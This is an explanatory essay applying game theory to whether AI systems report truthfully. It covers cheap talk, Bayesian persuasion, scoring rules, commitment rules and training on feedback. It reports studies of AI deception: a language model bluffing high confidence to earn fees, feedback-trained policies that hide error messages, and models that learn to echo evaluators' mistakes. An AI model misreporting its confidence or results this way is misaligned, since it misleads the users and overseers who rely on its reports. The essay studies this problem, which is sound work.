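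Ward and colleagues argue that the broad definition sets a high standard. If a developer could verify that an AI has no incentive to deceive in this sense, they would rule out lies, omissions and side effects. This is a good reason for the definition to cover the SmartVault game, where the human loses as much as if the AI had meant to mislead them. But the engineer's three examples show that an AI can leave the human badly informed without having an incentive to deceive, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds.

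The test of a truthful policy does not have this gap, and the AI's policy fails it in all three examples. Ward and colleagues were working on a way to remove the incentive to deceive from any game by constraining the AI's reward. A developer who used such a method would still have to check that the resulting policy was truthful.

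## How much truth survives when the AI wants something else

In every equilibrium of the Shutdown game, the human averages 0, the same as with no signal, although truthful signals would give them 1. When the AI's goals are closer to the human's, its reports can remain partly truthful. We can measure how much truth remains by comparing C, the most that any reporting policy could give the human, with what the human gets in equilibrium.

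### Talk that costs nothing

Suppose each update needs some amount of testing between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. The AI can tell the right amount, V, from its data. The engineer chooses an amount A and loses (A − V)². The AI's developer also sells testing services, so the AI prefers a little more testing than the update needs. It loses (A − V − b)², where b is its bias. Economists call the AI's reports cheap talk because the engineer can't check them and they affect losses only through the engineer's choice.

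Exact reports aren't credible here. If the engineer did whatever the AI said, the AI would overstate V by b. An engineer who expected this would subtract b, and the AI would then overstate V by more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium the sender, here the AI, in effect divides the scale into intervals and reports only which one V lies in. These vaguer reports are more credible because the AI can exaggerate only by moving up a whole interval, which may lead to more testing than even the AI wants.

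The boundaries between categories follow from the AI's preferences. The engineer responds to each category by choosing its midpoint. If V lies exactly on a boundary, the AI must be indifferent between the two categories, so its preferred amount, V + b, must be halfway between their midpoints. This makes each category longer than the one below it by 4b. N categories fit on the scale only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, and the engineer's average loss is then

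1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the loss from N categories of equal length, and the second is the extra loss because their lengths differ.

When b is 1/20, the AI's report can distinguish at most three categories, which run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and from 0.47 to 1. The engineer then loses about 0.016 on average, compared with 0.083 without a report and 0 with a fully truthful one, so the engineer still gets about four fifths of the value of the AI's data.

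| AI's bias b | Most categories possible | Engineer's average loss | Share of the data's value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.0003 | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 37% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 100% |

These figures assume the most informative equilibrium. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, there is also an equilibrium for every smaller number of categories. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, fixed errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, without changing the theorem.) With one category, the engineer ignores the AI, and the AI has no reason to say anything informative. This equilibrium exists even when b is 0 and both sides want the same thing. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, both sides are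 better off on average in the equilibrium with the most categories. That is a reason to expect it, but the players could still settle on another.

### When worse data make better reports

More data can make an AI less useful when its goals differ from the human's. Suppose the AI with a bias of 1/20 can tell only which tenth of the scale V lies in. If it reports the correct tenth, the engineer chooses the midpoint, which is 0.05 below the AI's preferred choice. If it reports the next tenth up, the engineer's choice is 0.05 above it. The AI gains nothing by exaggerating, so reporting the correct tenth is an equilibrium. The engineer then loses only 0.0008 on average, about a nineteenth of the loss with an AI that knows V exactly, and the AI is better off too.

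Green and Stokey (2007), in *A two-person game of information transmission*, studied this problem for two people who may disagree about both their goals and the initial probabilities. They found that improving the reporter's information may not make the two better off, and gave conditions under which it does. Green (1982), in *Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer*, analysed a related case in which the decision-maker commits to a rule for acting on reports. Better data can be harmful there too, but if the old and the new data each have only two possible results, data that are more informative in Blackwell's sense never harm the decision-maker.

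A yes-or-no test therefore carries less risk than a detailed one, because the AI can still lie but can't pick whichever finer distinction suits it best.

### When the AI commits to a policy

The AI in the testing example also does worse when the engineer doesn't believe it. Its average loss is always b² more than the engineer's. At a bias of b = 1/20, it loses 0.018 in the best equilibrium, but it would lose only 0.0025 if it could credibly report V. It would therefore gain by committing to report truthfully, for instance by having its developer fix and publish its reporting policy.

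Other AIs would commit to a different reporting policy. In the main example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to conduct and must report the result honestly, whatever it is.

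Of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

| Investigation | Defendants convicted | Judge's verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60% | 70% |
| One that always reveals the truth | 30% | 100% |

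The judge is right 70% of the time with or without the prosecutor's evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor's best strategy leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting after incriminating evidence. If the judge strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could incriminate a few more innocent people and still get convictions. A judge who is indifferent whenever they convict would do just as well by acquitting everyone, so the evidence doesn't help them.

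The same happens to the engineer when 40% of updates are faulty and the AI gets 1 for every update shipped. Without commitment, the engineer holds every update and both get 0. If the AI can commit, then out of every 100 updates it calls all 60 sound ones and 30 of the 40 faulty ones "sound". A third of the updates it calls "sound" are then faulty, and the engineer is just willing to ship them. The AI's average rises to 0.9 per update, but the engineer's stays at 0, compared with 6 under truthful reports.

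The engineer and the judge both know the policy and respond to it perfectly. Publishing an AI's policy therefore doesn't ensure that its reports are useful to the human, unless someone other than the AI chooses the policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow also find that, unlike in earlier models of communication, bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can make the sender reveal less.

### An AI that earns a fee when people rely on it

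People often use the same AI repeatedly, so it might report honestly to protect its reputation. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines this possibility in a two-round game. In each round, a user can do a task herself, which always succeeds, or pay less for the AI to attempt it. Suppose success is worth 10, doing the task herself costs 6, and the AI's fee is 2. She should then delegate if the AI's chance of success is above 60%.

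The AI knows whether its chance of completing the task is high or low, and it reports one or the other. Some AIs always report honestly. The rest are strategic and say whatever will earn them the most in fees. AIs also differ in ability, and the more able ones more often face tasks they can probably complete. The user doesn't know what kind of AI she has, and she sees how it performs only if she delegates.

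Arghal and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which strategic AIs report honestly in either round. In the last round they have no reputation left to protect, so if the user delegates only after a high report, they all send one. In the first round, if the user expected even strategic AIs to be honest, she would attribute every failure to bad luck. An AI could then claim high confidence in a task it would probably fail and collect the fee without damaging its reputation. Honest reporting can persist only where reports don't affect the AI's earnings, for example because the user would never delegate anyway.

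How much the AI exaggerates depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it claims high confidence every time. If one failure would end her trust and the AI cares enough about the next fee, it exaggerates on only some of the hard tasks. It exaggerates more often when she trusts it more, because she is then more willing to excuse a failure. Strategic AIs may also understate their confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks that fewer than half of all AIs are honest.

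The researchers put a language model in the AI's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 98% of the tasks it had been told it would probably complete, and on 56% of those it would probably fail. The false reports can't be honest mistakes, because the model had been told the true probabilities. The researchers tried 100 combinations of user beliefs and weights on the current fee, and in 75 of them the model bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks.

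The model bluffed less than theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium was to claim high confidence every time, it did so on about 72% of hard tasks. It estimated the payoff from each report, and its choices nearly always matched those estimates. But it predicted that the user would delegate only 68% of the time after a high report, when she always would, and it overestimated how much a failure would hurt its reputation. A model that predicted users' responses better might therefore bluff more.

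In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated how likely it was to be right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 73%. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy nearly doubled, from 10 to 19 percentage points. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% inside it.

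Arghal and colleagues then calculated how the bluffing in the first experiment would affect users. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest AI. Of this loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain, which no user could recover however well she understood the AI's policy. This part of the loss is the gap between C and the human's best response to the actual policy. The other 29% comes from taking the reports literally. A user who understood the policy perfectly would avoid that part but still lose about 48% of the possible gains.

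Greater AI ability reduces the user's losses but doesn't eliminate them. If every AI is strategic, a trusting user is worse off than with no AI unless at least 64% of the AIs are the abler kind. Even if all of them are, she loses 36% of the possible gains. These results come from one language model and a simulated user who follows the rules of probability exactly, so losses with real people could be larger or smaller.

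### Giving the AI a share in the result

The most direct way to make truthful reporting the AI's best policy is to give it the human's payoffs. Green points out that the decision-maker can then announce the best plan for acting on the data, and whoever reports the data has no reason to lie.

The AI's payoffs don't always have to match the engineer's exactly. Suppose the AI gets the engineer's payoff plus a bonus s for every update shipped. Shipping a faulty update is worth −20 + s to it, so as long as s is below 20, it still prefers to have faulty updates held, and truthful reporting is an equilibrium. A small bias doesn't change which act the AI prefers here because the only options are shipping and holding. In the testing example, the scale is continuous, so the AI can always gain from a small exaggeration, and even a tiny bias destroys some information.

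This tolerance shrinks when the AI's data leave some doubt. With a bonus of 5, the AI wants to ship any update whose probability of a fault is below 50%, while the engineer wants to ship only those below one third. So the AI would call some updates "sound" that the engineer should hold.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

An AI with other goals might still report truthfully if its pay depended on accuracy. Suppose it reports q as the probability of a fault. Once the truth is known, it receives

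k × (1 − (q − y)²)

where y is 1 if the update was faulty and 0 if it was sound, and k sets the size of the payment. If the AI thinks the probability is p, reporting q lowers its expected payment by k(q − p)², so it does best to report p. Payment schemes with this property are called proper scoring rules.

The guarantee can fail if the AI also cares what the engineer does. Suppose the AI gains s whenever the engineer ships, and the engineer ships whenever the report is below one third. If the AI thinks the probability of a fault is 40%, it has to understate it by about 7 percentage points to get the update shipped, which lowers its expected payment by 0.0044k. It will lie unless k is at least 225 times s. At 34%, k would have to be 22,500 times s. However large k is, the AI will still lie when the probability is close enough above one third, but a larger k limits the lies to updates where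 the engineer loses less by mistakenly shipping.

If the engineer knows s, a simpler solution is to deduct s from the AI's pay whenever they ship, so that the AI has no net stake in the decision. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill, 2026) studies what happens when the expert's stake is private. In its model, a manager forecasts demand and may personally gain or lose if the firm expands. Suppose that two different stakes are possible at every forecast, and the firm asks only for the forecast. Then a payment scheme can make truth a best policy for every manager only if the firm ignores the forecast when deciding whether to expand.

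The proof compares two managers with the same forecast but different stakes:

1. If both report truthfully, they face the same payments. A small change in the forecast therefore changes their expected payoffs by the same amount.
2. So the gap between their payoffs must be the same at every forecast.
3. At any one forecast, that gap equals the difference between their stakes times the probability that the firm expands.
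4. The difference between their stakes is fixed, so the probability of expansion must be the same at every forecast.

The firm can do better by also asking managers for their stakes. Suppose it earns 1 by expanding when demand is high and loses 1 by expanding when it is low. Forecasts are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and stakes between −1 and 1. The firm expands when a manager's reported forecast and stake add up to at least 1, and charges the manager 1 if it expands and demand is low. A manager with forecast p and stake θ then expects θ − (1 − p) from expansion. This is positive exactly when p + θ is greater than 1, so the manager has no reason to lie about either.

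Under this contract, the firm earns 1/6 on average, compared with the 1/4 it would earn if it could see the forecasts itself and expand without the managers' consent. In other cases the firm has to pay managers extra to be truthful, and may turn down profitable expansions to keep those payments low. Even small stakes can be surprisingly costly. Cowgill finds that making the range of possible stakes 1,000 times smaller makes the cost of not knowing them only about 100 times smaller.

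All of these payments require someone to find out what was true. Cowgill assumes that demand becomes known whether or not the firm expands. But if the engineer holds back an update, nobody may learn whether it was faulty. An AI that is paid for accuracy only when the engineer ships has a new reason to want updates shipped. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that guarantees of truthful forecasting can fail when the outcome depends on the decision. Self-fulfilling predictions are another such case. In Arghal and colleagues' game, the user can't pay for accuracy because the AI gets the same fee whether it succeeds or fails.

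Most questions to AI systems ask for an answer rather than a probability. Friedl and colleagues cite Heinrich's proof that no scoring rule can elicit the most probable value of a quantity that varies continuously. When the list of possible answers is finite, a fixed reward for each correct answer is enough, because the AI maximises its expected reward by giving the answer it thinks most probable.

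### A human who commits to a decision rule

The human can also influence the AI's reports without paying for them, by promising in advance how to respond to them. In the testing example with a bias of 1/20, the engineer could promise to do as much testing as the AI requests, up to 0.95. The AI would then request V + 0.05 whenever the limit allowed it. The engineer would lose about 0.0023 on average, compared with 0.016 in the best equilibrium without a promise.

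The engineer can get the same result from true statements. They ask the AI for V and promise to add 0.05 to whatever it reports, again up to 0.95. The AI now has no reason to exaggerate, because the rule already raises its report. This illustrates the revelation principle. Whitmeyer (2026) explains in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* that someone designing rules for others can replace any game with one in which the players report their information, and the new rules do whatever the players would have done themselves.

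The principle allows the human to do worse than if they had seen V. The engineer hears the exact value of V, but their promise then requires more testing than they want. If they broke the promise and chose V, they would lose nothing on that update, but an AI that expected this would not have reported V truthfully. At the extreme, an engineer who promises to ignore every report also makes truth one of the AI's best policies, because its reports have no effect. Green, who proves a version of the principle, notes that the best rule may respond to several reports in the same way, so the human gets true answers but does not use the differences between them.

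The engineer also loses nearly three times as much (0.0023) as they would with an AI that knew only the right tenth (0.0008). Better data can therefore harm the human even when they commit to the best limit.

Green proves that with two acts and two possible observations, a human who commits to a rule does either as well as if they had seen V or no better than if they had ignored the AI. If the AI wants every update shipped, any rule that ships more often after "sound" than after "faulty" gives it a reason to say "sound" every time, so committing to a rule doesn't help. If the AI prefers shipping sound updates and holding faulty ones, the engineer can follow its reports and do as well as if they had seen V.

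A third act can allow partial success. Suppose 30% of updates are faulty and the AI gets 1 whenever the engineer ships. The engineer can also hold an update and pay 2 for an outside audit. The result comes too late to ship the update, so auditing is always worse for the engineer than holding without an audit. If the audit finds a fault, the AI loses 4.

Even so, the engineer can gain by promising to audit one in five updates that the AI reports as "sound" and ship the rest. An AI that calls a faulty update "sound" then expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so it gains nothing by lying. With truthful reports, the engineer averages 0.7 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2) = 5.32. This is more than the 1 they would get without the AI's help, but less than 7 because they audit some updates they already know are sound. Green shows that the best rule may need both random choices and acts that are never good for the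 human in themselves.

Even with commitment, the AI may not report truthfully if other policies are just as good for it. Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle holds in every setting only if the designer assumes that the players will settle on the designer's favorite equilibrium. Under certain conditions, the designer can remove this problem by using unrestricted payments to make truthful reporting the only equilibrium, while still coming arbitrarily close to the original payoff.

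*Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) considers a human who can't use payments and expects the worst. The agent cares only about what the human does, not about the true state. If the human fully commits to a rule, the agent can always make its messages uninformative, so the human can't count on doing better than with no messages. The human can sometimes secure more by committing only part of the time.

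In Iakovlev's introductory example, the state is low or high, and the agent always wants the human to choose as high a number as possible between 0 and 1. Half the time, the human follows a fixed rule, choosing 0 after the message "low" and 1 after "high". The rest of the time, they choose whatever they think best. In the only equilibrium where the agent's message varies, the agent says "high" when the state is low and "low" when it is high. A human who is free to choose infers the true state and does the opposite of the fixed rule, so both messages are equally good for the agent on average.

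The agent's messages in this example are always false, but they still reveal all of its information. The fixed rule responds wrongly every time, so the human would need a better one. Iakovlev shows that when the agent has only two possible pieces of information, the human can mix a rule with discretion in a way that guarantees as much as full commitment achieves in its best equilibrium. The guarantee does not cover the equilibrium in which the agent always sends the same message, which no such mixture can eliminate.

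### Training with feedback

Payments and promises take the AI's goals as given, but developers can also try to change those goals through training. Friedl and colleagues compare the two approaches using a second-price auction, in which bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. Bidders have this reason to be truthful only because the seller hands over the object. Training, by contrast, is supposed to produce an AI that answers people's questions honestly even when it gets nothing for doing so.

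Feedback can also reward an AI for looking good. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed training on human preferences when people see only part of what the AI does. They proved that if what people see depends predictably on what happens, any suboptimal policy this training favors has at least one of two faults. It may lead people to overestimate its performance, for example by hiding error messages from a failed installation, or it may give up real performance to make a better impression, for example by filling the screen with unnecessary logs. Feedback would be right on average if people knew the AI's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, but they can't be expected to know the policy of an AI that is still in training.

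Friedl and colleagues' two impossibility theorems concern an AI that answers questions and gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches an evaluator's verdict, and 0 otherwise. Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make *learnable* mistakes in training, meaning that for some data, the AI's best guess about the truth would differ from its best guess about the verdict. Every AI that performs optimally on those data gives the evaluator's answer.

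Whether an AI can learn an evaluator's mistake depends on how predictable the mistake is, not on how often the evaluator is wrong overall. Suppose an engineer judges code and gives the wrong verdict at random 40% of the time. The correct verdict is still the most likely one, so the AI still does best by giving it. Now suppose the engineer is right about everything except one rare kind of timing fault, which they nearly always miss. The AI gets more reward by calling code with that fault "correct". More careful evaluation that removes only the random errors therefore won't make the AI honest.

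Matching the engineer's verdict is dishonest only if the AI knows the verdict is wrong. An AI with the same blind spot as the engineer would give the same wrong answer honestly. To rule this out, the proof uses Richens and Everitt's result that capable agents learn accurate models of their environment. Because it relies on that result, the theorem doesn't cover an AI that benefits from what people do with its answers.

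Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make mistakes only outside training. Its proof expresses the ambiguity in the code example as two possible goals for the AI, which are to give the most probable answer or to match the evaluator's verdict. Exactly the same policies are optimal for both goals in training, so a method that doesn't distinguish between optimal AIs may produce one that tries to match the verdict everywhere.

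By the same reasoning, training may produce an honest AI, since an honest AI would also perform optimally. The theorem doesn't establish which AI is more likely. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce either AI, so indifference depends on what the developers know as much as on the method. The theorem would not apply if developers could establish that a method tended to produce the honest AI, perhaps because honest answers were simpler to compute.

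A scoring rule doesn't avoid the problem if the evaluator's verdict stands in for the truth. The AI would then do best to report the probability that the evaluator will say "faulty", which can be very different from the probability of a fault. Developers could narrow the gap by testing the AI in situations where the evaluator makes mistakes but the truth later becomes known. For example, they could plant subtle faults in code, so that they know the right answer even when an engineer reading the code would not. This excludes an AI that repeats the engineer's verdict on that code, but leaves the same ambiguity for any kind of fault that nobody has thought to plant.
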